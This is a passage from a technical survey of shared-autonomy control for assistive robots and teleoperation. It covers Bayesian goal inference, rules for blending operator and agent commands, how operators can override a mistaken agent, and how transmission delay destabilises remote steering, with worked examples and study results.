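The cost might be the distance left to the goal after the input. β measures how reliably the operator chooses good inputs. At zero, every input is equally likely, and at large values the operator almost always picks the best one.

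Suppose tofu is on the left and rice is on the right, and the agent initially thinks the user is equally likely to want either. Someone who wants the tofu pushes left three times out of four, and someone who wants the rice pushes right three times out of four. Each push to the left therefore multiplies the odds of tofu by three. After one push, the probability of tofu is 3/4. After two it is 9/10, and after three it is 27/28, or about 96 percent.

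If the operator then decides to have rice, the first push to the right only brings the probability of tofu back to 9/10. Three pushes to the right return the odds to even, and another three make rice as probable as tofu was. After ten pushes to the left, returning to even odds would take ten to the right.

A higher β makes each push count for more. Doubling β in this example would make each push multiply the odds by nine, so three pushes would give tofu a probability of 729/730. A mistaken push would also distort the estimate more. The update rate matters too, because the formula treats each input as new evidence. If the software read the joystick ten times a second and tripled the odds each time, holding the stick left for one second would put the odds at 59,049 to 1.

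The problem is worse when the decoder depends on these probabilities. Losey and colleagues simulated operators who steered towards one of two coffee cups and then changed their minds. If they did so late enough, they could not reach the other cup, because by then the decoder used every joystick position to adjust the grasp on the first. The researchers solved this by rewarding the decoder in training for keeping some inputs that led towards each goal.

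### When the true goal is missing

Bayesian inference can assign probability only to the goals on its list. Suppose the operator wants a glass of water that the agent has not considered, and that each push towards it has a probability of 0.03 if the goal is tofu and 0.01 if it is rice. Both goals explain the pushes poorly, but tofu explains each one three times better than rice. After three pushes, the agent gives tofu a probability of 27/28, as if the operator had been steering towards it, because the rescaling step discards the evidence that neither goal fits.

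Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, using a simulated arm programmed with two possible goals while the operator steered towards a third. The agent's estimated probability for one of the wrong goals quickly rose to 1. Because the agent was given more control as that probability rose, the operator's share of control fell to zero.

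Their solution was to estimate β separately for each goal instead of fixing it in advance. The estimate is

β = tk / [2(λ + extra cost)],

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in an action, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate from becoming infinite. The *extra cost* compares the best possible route to the goal with a route that starts with what the operator has already done and continues as well as possible from there. Someone who heads straight for the tofu has almost no extra cost, so β for tofu is high. Someone who heads for the water has a large extra cost for both foods. If β is low for every goal, the agent leaves the operator in control and can ask for demonstrations of the new task.

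Eleven people tried this method in simulation, using a keyboard instead of a joystick. The method did as well as standard assistance when the agent knew the goal. When the agent didn't know the goal, participants made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with standard assistance, and did about as well as with no help. After each person demonstrated pouring at a new location five times, the agent could help with that too.

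Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very erratic operator with a familiar goal can look like an operator with a new goal. The method might therefore withdraw help from people whose impairments or input devices make their signals noisy, and these people may need it most. The participants were mostly students or others from a university campus with technical backgrounds, so the study cannot show how often this would happen.

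### Goals from language models

Until recently, designers usually had to write the list of goals or train the agent on each task. Vision-language models, which can describe an image and reason about it in words, can now suggest goals for a new scene. In *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), one such model proposes combinations of skills and objects, such as pouring pasta into a pot, and another model chooses among them based on a short stretch of the operator's steering. If someone carries a jar of pasta past a laptop on the way to a pot, the model can infer that the jar is for the pot, even while the jar is closer to the laptop.

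The system runs the second model several times in parallel and offers help only if enough answers agree. The operator accepts or rejects the offer with a key. Thirteen able-bodied people used the system to control a mobile robot in three household tasks and succeeded 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent when they steered without help. With a version that used Bayesian inference to choose the object, they succeeded only 45.0 percent of the time, so a wrong inference can leave the operator worse off than no inference.

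In September 2026, Fu, Xu and colleagues, in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, combined a language model's suggestions with Bayesian updating. Their method is a *particle filter*, which tracks something hidden by keeping a set of guesses, or particles, reweighting them as evidence arrives and replacing them over time. Here each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven". The method works as follows:

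1. Software turns camera images into a written description of the scene, and a language model proposes goals in many parallel calls.
2. The software groups proposals that mean the same thing and stops when it estimates that a further proposal has at most a 5 percent chance of being new. It makes that estimate from the share of proposals that have come up only once, so one such proposal among twenty is few enough. Goals that the model proposed more often start with more weight.
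3. For each goal, the agent works out how it would move the arm and compares that movement with the operator's joystick input, averaged over one second. It multiplies the goal's weight by exp[β(cos θ + 1)], where θ is the angle between the two movements, and rescales the weights.
4. If one goal's weight passes 0.8, the agent adds a small amount of its own movement towards that goal. If the operator is steering away from every goal, it adds nothing.
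5. The language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes, taking into account which ones the operator has completed or rejected.

With a fixed list of goals, this reduces to the older kind of Bayesian inference. The method also limits every weight to 0.95, which makes it easier for the user to change their mind. In the tofu and rice example, the odds could never exceed 19 to 1, so three pushes to the right would be enough to favour the rice, however many pushes to the left came before.

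The check for a missing goal is fairly weak, since it detects one only if the operator steers more than 90 degrees away from every goal on the list. If someone reached for an unlisted glass just beyond the tofu, the check would miss it and the agent would start helping them reach the tofu. The new proposals make the glass more likely to be added to the list, and the agent's contribution is small enough for the operator to overrule.

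Fu and colleagues compared their method with plain joystick control, *SAPS* and *CASPER* in a study of 12 people from a university campus, who did tabletop tasks in three scenes. The researchers gave the agent a library of relevant skills for the first two scenes. In the third, it started with none, so participants had to steer through each task once while the agent recorded them. The language model then wrote code to help the next time.

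In the first two scenes, participants succeeded more often and finished sooner with the new method than with *SAPS* or *CASPER*. In the third, their success rate with the new method reached 100 percent on the third attempt, compared with about 67 percent with *SAPS*. Participants repeated the third scene only with the new method, so practice may explain some of that improvement. The researchers put printed markers on the objects to help the agent recognise them, so the results do not include mistakes in identifying objects.

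*CASPER* did much worse here than in its own study. It often predicted the wrong goal, and participants complained that it "kept interrupting". The two studies used different robots, tasks and underlying models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method.

Eleven of the 12 participants liked the new method best, and the other preferred the plain joystick. Success rates and completion times were similar for the new method and the plain joystick, but people spent a smaller share of the time steering when they used the new method.

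## How are the operator's command and the agent's own choice combined?

Even when the agent has a good estimate of the goal, its plan for getting there may differ from the operator's joystick command. The arm can make only one movement at a time, so the designer needs a rule, called *arbitration*, for how much weight to give each.

### Linear blending

One of the most common rules is a weighted average:

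action = (1 − β) × operator's command + β × agent's action

Here β is the agent's share of control, from 0 (full operator control) to 1 (full agent control). It is unrelated to the β that measured the operator's reliability in goal inference.

Suppose the operator pushes left at full speed (−1), the agent plans to go right at full speed (+1), and β is 0.6. The result is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) = 0.2, so the arm drifts right while the operator holds the joystick fully left. To move the arm left, the operator's command would have to be more than 1.5 times as large as the agent's, but the joystick is already at its limit. When the two commands are opposite and both at full speed, the arm moves in the operator's direction if β is below 0.5, stops if β is exactly 0.5, and moves in the agent's direction if β is above 0.5.

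Most systems vary β during the task. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, increased it with the agent's confidence about the goal but never let it exceed 0.8, so that the operator always had some control. At that cap, an operator who pushes left at full speed against the agent still moves right, at 0.6. However, the push also affects the agent's confidence:

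confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement is +1 if the operator pushes straight towards an object at full strength and −1 if they push straight away from it. When the hand has almost reached an object, pushing away from it lowers the confidence from about 1.0 to 0.4, which also reduces the agent's share of control.

Other designers give the operator a larger share whenever the two commands disagree. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes a rule for a robotic arm that people control with brain signals. It guarantees each operator a minimum share, adjusted to their abilities, and raises that share when their command differs greatly from the agent's, so that they can break away from the agent's choice. The rule in *BlenDAgger* (2026) also gives the operator more control if their input is large or if the agent's current situation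 is unlike those in its training data. It changes the shares gradually to give the operator time to react.

### Three blending rules on the same robot

The researchers behind *SAPS* compared three ways to combine a joystick with a pretrained robot model. The first was a fixed blend, with β at 0.5. The second was takeover, which gave the operator full control of the arm whenever they moved the joystick. The third set β according to the angle θ between the two commands:

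β = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

β is 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are opposite. An operator who pushes directly against the agent therefore gets almost complete control. Under all three rules, the agent had full control while the joystick was at rest.

| Rule | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
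| Joystick alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blend based on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the fixed blend did no better than the joystick alone and did not reduce participants' workload. One simulated task required a long movement opposite to the agent's, and two equally weighted commands in opposite directions largely cancel out. The ranking of takeover and the agreement rule reversed between simulation and the real arm, so the study does not show which is better.

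Averaging does not work for the gripper, which has to either open or close. The researchers therefore prevented the agent from reversing the operator's choice for a while (five seconds on the real arm).

Even for movement, blending a safe command from the operator with a safe command from the agent can produce an unsafe path, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The operator steers 45 degrees to the left to go around it, and the agent steers 45 degrees to the right. If each command gets an equal share, the wheelchair drives straight into the pillar. The agreement rule would not prevent this, because the two commands are at right angles, which makes β 0.5.

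### Helping before the goal is certain

Blending systems usually give little help until one goal looks likely. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, developed an agent that can help while several goals are still possible. It keeps a probability for each goal and chooses the action a that minimises the expected cost:

Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

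The sum runs over all the goals. b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the state of the arm, and u is the operator's input. Q_g is the total cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible until the arm reaches g.

An exact solution would have to account for everything the agent might learn later, which is generally too much to compute. *Hindsight optimisation* simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent will know the goal for certain at the next step. This assumption lets the agent choose an action 50 times a second, but it also means the agent never moves just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the operator keeps providing information by steering.

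In their experiments, the agent moved towards all the distant goals at once, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the tofu is 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the rice is 45 degrees to the right. A full-speed movement towards either one has forward and sideways parts of 0.71 each. If both are equally likely, the sideways parts cancel and the agent moves forward at 0.71. If the probability of tofu rises to 3/4, the agent also moves left at 0.35. When the hand is directly between two equally likely foods, the movements cancel completely, so the agent cannot help until the operator makes one goal more likely.

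The arm adds the agent's movement to the operator's instead of averaging them, so the operator's push keeps its full strength. The agent estimates the goal only from the operator's joystick input. If it also counted the movements it had added, each movement towards the tofu would be treated as more evidence that the operator wanted the tofu, and the agent could become certain of a goal without any input from the operator.

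Javdani and colleagues compared this method, hindsight optimisation, with a blending system in which the agent's share of control grew as the robot's hand approached an object. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make the robot pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation, but felt less in control. Slightly more of them seemed to prefer blending, although the difference was not statistically significant. Some of those who liked hindsight optimisation let the arm move mostly by itself and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the agent's movements.

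In the second study's harder task, twenty-two people tried to line up a fork with one of three bites of food, using a two-axis joystick with three modes. With hindsight optimisation, they succeeded more often and finished sooner than with blending or the joystick alone, and eight of them never needed to switch modes. Blending was not significantly better than the joystick alone in success rate, time or number of mode switches.

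For 69 percent of the time, the blending system could not confidently predict the goal. The hardest part of the task came at the beginning, when participants had to turn the fork to point downwards, and one said that "most of the hard work was done by me". Hindsight optimisation could start this turn immediately because every bite required it. The study therefore gives better evidence for helping early than against averaging. A blending system that turned the fork before it had predicted which bite the operator wanted might have closed much of the gap.

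Participants also tried a fully autonomous arm. It was the fastest, but it chose which bite to take and succeeded no more often than hindsight optimisation. Some people corrected small errors in where the arm had located the food, which improved the fork's position.

### Choosing the nearest good action

Hindsight optimisation needs a list of goals and a way to calculate the cost of reaching each one. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained an agent that needs neither. It learns by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Part of the score is for things any operator would want, such as keeping an aircraft level, and part comes from the operator, who may only indicate at the end whether the attempt succeeded.

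From this experience, the agent learns to estimate the value of each action, Q(a), given what its sensors detect and what the operator is doing. It then takes the action most similar to the operator's, among those that satisfy

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) × (Q_max − Q_min).

Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst available actions, and α is the agent's tolerance for actions that are less than ideal. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the worst is worth 0, and the operator's chosen action is worth 4. If α is 0.5, an action must be worth at least 5, so the agent takes the qualifying action most similar to the operator's. If α is 0.6, the threshold falls to 4 and the agent takes the operator's action. The agent always takes the action it considers best when α is 0 and always follows the operator's command when α is 1.

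The researchers tested the agent on *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The agent could not see the flags, so it relied on the player to show it where to land. One simulated player knew where to land but reacted slowly, repeating its previous action 85 percent of the time. This player succeeded in 15 percent of attempts and crashed in 75 percent when it played alone. With the agent's help, it succeeded in 28.7 percent and crashed in 18.6 percent. The agent on its own succeeded in only 2.6 percent. Avoiding crashes was evidently easier for the agent than finding the landing site, since it could keep the spacecraft stable without knowing where the flags were.

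Reddy (2018), in a Robohub article with the same title, also describes tests with human players and a real drone. The pilot had to land the drone on a small pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The agent had the pad's location but no information about which object the pilot wanted to see. Pilot and agent together did significantly better than either alone. Reddy explains that people steer by watching the effects of their inputs, so their steering can get worse if the software keeps ignoring those inputs. The agent therefore stays as close to the operator's command as its threshold allows.

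### Intervening only when the operator's action is worse

A more selective agent can leave the operator's action unchanged most of the time. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Interventional Diffusion Assistance*, in which the agent replaces an action only if it estimates that its own would be better for every possible goal. The paper's version of *Lunar Lander* had nine possible landing sites. If a burst of thrust to the left is worse than the agent's action for eight sites but better for the ninth, the player's command goes ahead. An action that would flip the spacecraft over is bad for all nine, so the agent can replace it.

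The agent's alternative comes from a *diffusion model*, a neural network that has learned to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in steps. Here, the training data were an expert player's actions, without any information about the landing site. The software adds some noise to the operator's command, and the network removes it. The result keeps some of the original command but is closer to what the expert might have done. Adding more noise makes the result more like the expert's actions and less like the operator's. An earlier method used these altered commands all the time.

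Eight people each made 90 attempts at the game alone, 90 with the constant copilot and 90 with the selective one. They were not told which condition was active.

| Result | Player alone | Constant copilot | Selective copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed outside the flags | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

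Both copilots prevented most crashes, but the constant one often kept players from landing at all or brought them down in the wrong place. The selective copilot almost eliminated these problems, although it allowed more than twice as many crashes. The game counts crashes and timeouts alike as failures, but with a real aircraft, the constant copilot's lower crash rate might be worth the missed landings.

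Constant help was even worse for a skilled operator who needed precision. In another simulation, a two-jointed arm had to touch targets that could appear anywhere within its reach. An expert simulated operator hit 18.8 targets per minute alone, none with the constant copilot, and 18.8 with the selective one. McMahan and colleagues suggest that the constant copilot could not infer a target's exact position from the operator's actions. When the simulated operator often made random movements, the selective copilot raised the rate from 1.6 to 3.3 targets per minute.

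McMahan and colleagues prove that selective intervention does not lower the expected score of an operator who is already close to optimal. The proof assumes the agent has good estimates of each action's value. When they trained the agent in a simulator, its estimates were poor in unfamiliar situations unless training started from many different positions.

### Faster generative models

Removing noise in many small steps takes time, which is a problem when the agent has to respond many times a second. FlashBack, a method from 2025, uses *consistency models*, which can reach the final result in one or a few steps. According to *SAPS*, this makes it fast enough for real-time control.

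Other recent methods let the operator influence a robot model while it generates a movement. *Assistron*, the joystick-and-voice system from the opening section, includes the operator's commands in this process. *Flow Reversal Steering* (2026) takes a rough movement from the operator and runs the model backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. The model then uses that noise to generate a similar movement of the kind it learned in training.

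The *SAPS* rules are simpler because they use only the model's finished action. Expert operators using the agreement rule achieved an average success rate of 93 percent on 34 short simulated tasks. The model alone achieved 45 percent, and two methods that guided it from within achieved 66 and 80 percent. The comparison does not show that changing the finished action makes better use of the same information, because the operators could make corrections throughout each task, while one of the other methods received only a target position and the other a description of the desired result.

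A small amount of steering can help a capable model. In a harder simulation, the robot had to do five tasks in a row. The model completed all five in 19 of 30 attempts by itself and in 23 with an operator, who gave input less than 14 percent of the time.

A copilot can also add small corrections to whatever the operator does. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested this approach on three delicate assembly tasks, and operators succeeded more often and worked faster with the copilot than without it. In one task, the copilot handled the part that needed precision, holding the gripper steady above a peg, while the operator decided when to grasp it.

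### Copilots for brain–computer interfaces

A copilot helps more when the input is noisy, as with brain signals recorded through the scalp. Phang and Hirata (2023) combined commands from such signals with the actions of a reinforcement-learning agent, and the combination did significantly better than either alone.

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system for controlling a cursor or a robot arm, which engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in September 2025. The user wears a cap that records brain activity, and software translates its signals into movements. An AI system with a camera observes these movements, infers what the user is trying to do and helps the user do it.

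The engineers tested the system with three people without motor impairments and one man who was paralysed from the waist down. In one task, participants moved the cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to new positions. Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and could not complete the task without it. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that his success rate with the arm was 93 percent. In the cursor task, he reached targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot as without it, and the other participants were 2.1 times as fast.

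A copilot can help so much partly because there are few possible goals. Choosing one of eight targets takes only three bits, so an agent that can recognise the targets needs much less information from the user than a system that relies on brain signals for every movement. The benefit would probably be smaller on a crowded table or with a task the agent did not recognise.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer at Miguel Hernández University of Elche, called the work a preliminary proof of concept. He noted that it included only one patient and that the tasks did not represent everyday activities. None of the participants had lost the use of their hands, though people who have are among the most likely to need such a device.

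Noisy signals also make it harder for the operator to correct the copilot. A rule that gives the operator more control when the two commands differ works well if the operator intended the difference, but if the software has misread the operator's signal, the rule gives more weight to the misread command.

### When the agent is confidently wrong

An agent can be almost certain and still choose the wrong goal or the wrong movement. The table uses the first example again, in which the operator commands full speed to the left and the agent has chosen full speed to the right.

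| Rule | What the arm does | How the operator can overcome the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blending with β fixed at 0.6 | Moves right at 0.2 | Cannot, with the joystick already at its limit |
| Blending with β at a cap of 0.8 | Moves right at 0.6 | Keep pushing, if this lowers the agent's confidence enough |
| Equal blend | Stops | Cannot, unless the agent slows down |
| Blend based on agreement | Moves left at 0.995 | Push directly against the agent |
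| Takeover | Moves left at full speed | Move the joystick |
| Hindsight optimisation | Stops, if both movements are equally fast | Keep pushing until another goal becomes more likely |
| Nearest good action | Makes the most similar movement that the agent considers good enough | Choose another action above the agent's threshold |
| Selective intervention | Moves left, unless the agent estimates that its own action is better for every goal | Choose an action that the agent rates at least as highly for one goal |

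The operator can override the agent most easily under takeover, and almost as easily under blending based on agreement, but the correction may not last. With either rule in *SAPS*, the agent regains full control when the operator lets go of the joystick, and the software keeps no estimate of the goal that the push could have changed. The operator therefore has to move the arm somewhere from which the agent will do the right thing. This often works. In a simulation where an object was at least 15 centimetres from its usual place, the agent succeeded 22.9 percent of the time by itself and more than 93 percent of the time with an expert operator's help. If the agent still headed for the wrong object from the arm's new position, the operator would have to correct it again.

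With hindsight optimisation, a correction can last because each push changes the probabilities of the goals. This helps only if the right goal is among those the agent considers. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, the position of a bite detected by the camera was sometimes wrong. The participant could move the fork to the right place, but the agent kept moving it back. Pushing longer did not help, because the agent had no goal at the correct position. The researchers suggest that the agent should detect this kind of struggle and reduce its assistance.

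Blending has the same weakness. Belsare and colleagues tested a blending system with 18 people and sometimes gave it wrong or incomplete information about the objects the participants might want. In these cases, the system's help made the tasks harder and frustrated participants, and a version that found the objects with a camera worked better.

The two rules that compare the values of actions can be the hardest for the operator to overcome, because the operator's command must pass a test that the agent sets. Suppose a drone is landing and its pilot sees a child run onto the pad, but the agent can't detect the child. If the agent's only goal is to land there, it may rate every attempt to steer away as worse than continuing. With selective intervention, it could replace the pilot's command each time. Steering away for longer would help only if the drone reached a position where the agent's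 estimates were different.

However, the rules that are easiest for the operator to override also protect least against the operator's mistakes. In *Lunar Lander*, takeover would have given players full control whenever they used the joysticks, so they would probably have crashed almost as often as they did alone. The selective copilot prevented most of those crashes because it could overrule the players.

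A separate override button would let the designer keep this protection while allowing the operator to overrule the agent. With the rule that chooses the nearest good action, for example, the button could set α to 1, so that the agent carries out every command as given. The drone's pilot could still steer away from the child if they realised the agent was blocking their commands and pressed the button in time.

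## What happens when the operator's input arrives late?

An override helps only if it arrives while it can still change the outcome. Operators react to what they see, which may already be out of date, and their response takes time to reach the agent. A short delay can make steering unstable, and a delay of several seconds usually makes people give up continuous steering.

### Why delay turns correction into oscillation

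Suppose an operator is using a joystick to keep a dot on a target, and the picture on the screen is half a second old. When the dot reaches the target, the screen still shows it to the left, so the operator keeps pushing right. By the time the screen shows the dot on the target, the dot has moved past it. The operator pushes left, and the same thing happens in the other direction. The swings get smaller if the pushes are gentle and larger if they are strong.

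The *crossover model* gives the boundary between the two cases. Duane McRuer, an engineer who studied how pilots fly aircraft, found that people adapt their steering to the machine, so that operator and machine together follow much the same rule whatever the machine is:

speed of the correction at time t = ω_c × error at time (t − τ)

Engineers model the operator and machine together as Y_h Y_p ≈ ω_c e^(−τs)/s, where Y_h is the operator, Y_p is the machine, ω_c is the strength of the correction, e^(−τs) is the delay and 1/s is the conversion of speed to position. According to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), the delay τ includes both signal travel time and the lag of the operator's nerves and muscles. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) treats the model as a simple, widely used description of manual control whose two main parameters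 are the delay and the strength of the correction.

That strength is ω_c, the *crossover frequency*, measured in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians). The operator can largely correct errors that change more slowly than ω_c, but not those that change faster. At exactly ω_c, each correction is as large as the error that prompted it, so everything depends on timing. The step from speed to position puts the correction a quarter of a cycle behind, or π/2 radians, and the delay adds another ω_c × τ. If the total reaches half a cycle, the correction pushes the dot the same way it is already swinging. The amount left before that happens is the *phase margin*:

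phase margin = π/2 − ω_c × τ

Swings die out if the margin is positive and grow if it is negative, so the crossover frequency must stay below π/(2τ). At that limit, the dot swings back and forth indefinitely, and each full swing takes four times the delay.

| Source of delay | Total delay | Highest stable crossover frequency | Length of one swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.3 s | 5.2 rad/s | 1.2 s |
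| Operator and a 0.5 s link | 0.8 s | 2.0 rad/s | 3.2 s |
| Operator and an Earth–Moon round trip of 2.6 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 rad/s | 11.6 s |

The link delay is the time the picture takes to reach the operator plus the time the command takes to reach the machine. In practice, operators have to stay well below the frequency limits in the table to stop the swings quickly. Keeping a phase margin of π/4 would halve each limit.

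The same calculation shows how much extra delay a particular way of steering can tolerate. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) defines the *delay margin* as the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency. An operator with a delay of 0.3 seconds who steers at 3 radians per second has a phase margin of 0.67 radians, and so a delay margin of 0.22 seconds. If that operator moves to a link that adds half a second of delay and keeps steering the same way, the swings will grow. To prevent this, they have to correct more gently and tolerate larger errors for longer.

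Gentler steering does not help if the system is unstable by itself, like the one-metre rod from the discussion of data rates. The rod's deviation grows 2.5-fold in 0.3 seconds, 12-fold in 0.8 seconds and about 8,000-fold in 2.9 seconds. Even if a link to the Moon carried millions of bits per second, far more than the data-rate theorem requires, the rod would fall over before the first correction arrived.

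### Move and wait

The crossover model assumes that the operator steers continuously. In the 1960s, Sheridan and Ferrell, who later introduced the term "supervisory control", studied what people do when the delay is too long for that. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they had people grasp a small block with a manipulator that moved in two directions, under delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Ferrell tested both simple and complex tasks in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965). Most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a movement without relying on feedback, stopped, waited to see where the manipulator had ended up, then moved again.

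This *move-and-wait* strategy prevents the oscillation, because the operator never corrects an error that an earlier command has already dealt with. Its cost is time, which Ferrell could predict accurately from people's performance without a delay. In simplified form,

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time).

Suppose a task takes 8 seconds without a delay and needs four waits, and the operator's reaction time is 0.2 seconds. The task should take about 13 seconds with a 1.0-second delay and about 22 seconds with a 3.2-second delay. The number of waits depends on how accurate each movement has to be, so a delay adds much less time to a task with a loose fit than to one with a tight fit.

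Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether Ferrell's results held for an arm with six degrees of freedom that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. Three people used it while watching a television picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. To produce the delay, Black recorded the picture on one video recorder and played the same tape back on a second, with 26.25 inches of tape between their heads moving at 7.5 inches per second. Curtains hid the arm and white noise masked its motors, so the operators had no earlier clues about what it was doing.

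The participants stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version. In the harder peg task, for example, a half-inch peg had to go into a hole only an eighth of an inch wider. The move-and-wait strategy worked for all the tasks, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Black also timed three parts of each task: getting the object, transporting it and positioning it. The delay consistently increased the share of time spent on positioning, which needed the most precision. There were only three participants, but the pattern is what Ferrell's formula predicts, since precise work needs more corrections and each correction adds another wait.

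The strategy also needs a task that stays still while the operator waits. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of delays in remote surgery, found that people began alternating between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds. This kept their tracking accurate but made them slower. When the researchers set a pace that prevented pausing, accuracy got much worse beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. Remote driving in traffic has the same problem, because other cars keep moving while the driver waits for a new picture.

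### Ways to cope with delay

A *predictive display* shows the operator where the machine should be by now. As soon as the operator gives a command, software applies it to a model of the machine and draws the result over the delayed picture. The operator steers the drawing, and the real machine follows later. The ground crew of ROTEX, a robot on the Space Shuttle, used a predicted picture of this kind.

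With a perfect model, the link's delay no longer affects steering. An operator on Earth controlling a machine on the Moon would face only their own 0.3-second delay, and the highest stable crossover frequency would rise from 0.5 to 5.2 radians per second. However, the model can predict only the effects it includes. If a block slips out of the gripper, the drawing keeps showing it there until the signal arrives 1.3 seconds later, and a correction takes another 1.3 seconds to reach the machine. Predictive displays therefore work best when the operator's commands cause most of what happens.

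Another remedy is to send goals instead of movements, as in supervisory control. A peg task with ten waits and a delay of 3.5 seconds involves at least 35 seconds of waiting. If the operator can send "put the peg in that hole" and the arm uses its own sensors to do so, the task needs only one wait.

The designer also has to decide what the agent does while it waits. A robot arm can usually hold still, but a truck on a freeway needs a safer option. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

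An answer that arrives after the situation has changed can be worse than none. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, told the same senator in its letter that it blocks expired commands. Motional, another driverless-car company, has the car check its surroundings again as it carries out a suggestion. Similarly, if an operator takes an hour to approve a software agent's request to delete a folder, the agent could first check that nobody has added files to it. An agent that learns from its operator may also connect a late "no" with the wrong action.

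### A car controlled by brain signals

A car driven from a distance keeps moving during the long delay before each command arrives. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50-year-old man in California with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs). Surgeons had implanted electrodes in two parts of his brain involved in planning and making movements. By imagining that he was moving his right thumb, he moved a cursor sideways to steer a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan, some 3,000 kilometres away, and up or down to change its speed. He watched live video from a camera on the car. The researchers limited the car to 4 miles per hour, kept other traffic away and had a safety driver on board.

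Zou and colleagues measured the lag by comparing the cursor's position with the movement of the road in the video. Their measurement includes the signal's trip to Michigan, the car's mechanical response and the video's trip back, but not the man's reaction time.

| Task | Average lag | Distance covered during the lag at top speed | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity, a mock town for testing cars | 1.33 s | 2.4 m | 0.780 |
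| Obstacle course | 0.75 s | 1.3 m | 0.939 |
| Simulated town | 0.20 s | 0.4 m | 0.924 |

The score starts with the fraction of the route completed. Each collision multiplies it by 0.8, and each lane deviation, missed stop sign or red light multiplies it by 0.9. On the real courses, a near-collision in which the safety driver had to take over also counted as a collision. The Mcity average is slightly below 0.8, the score for an otherwise perfect run with one collision, while the obstacle-course average is above 0.9, the score for one with a single lane deviation.

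The man drove four routes in Mcity, once each, in 2.5 to 7.5 minutes. At 4 miles per hour, he cannot have driven more than half a mile on any of them. He was allowed to ignore traffic lights and stop signs in Mcity. He made 36 runs on the obstacle course, which had stop signs and narrower lanes.

Zou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.953 between lag and score after adjusting for route length. The negative correlation fits the crossover model, but the three tasks also differed in their rules, layout and number of runs, and only one person drove with brain signals. The study therefore cannot show how much of the difference in scores the lag caused.

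Slow reactions do not seem to have been his main problem. In a separate simulation, an obstacle appeared in front of an otherwise self-driving car, and he had to brake by imagining a finger movement. He took 0.29 seconds on average when he imagined moving his right index finger, less than a group of 20 people without paralysis who clicked a mouse. In the simulated town, where he could also brake with an imagined click, his driving score was higher than the group's average of 0.823. He had practised longer than they had, so the comparison mainly shows that the brain signals were good enough for this kind of driving.

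Distance explains little of the lag either, since light in an optical fibre takes only about 0.03 seconds to travel 3,000 kilometres and back. Zou and colleagues attribute the lag mainly to digital communication, including the availability and bandwidth of the wireless network. Better equipment could remove much of it. If the driver's own delay is 0.3 seconds, cutting the lag from 1.33 to 0.20 seconds would raise the highest stable crossover frequency from about 1.0 to 3.1 radians per second. With the Mcity lag, a car going 30 miles per hour would travel 18 metres before the driver saw the effect of turning the wheel.

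### Remote assistance for driverless cars

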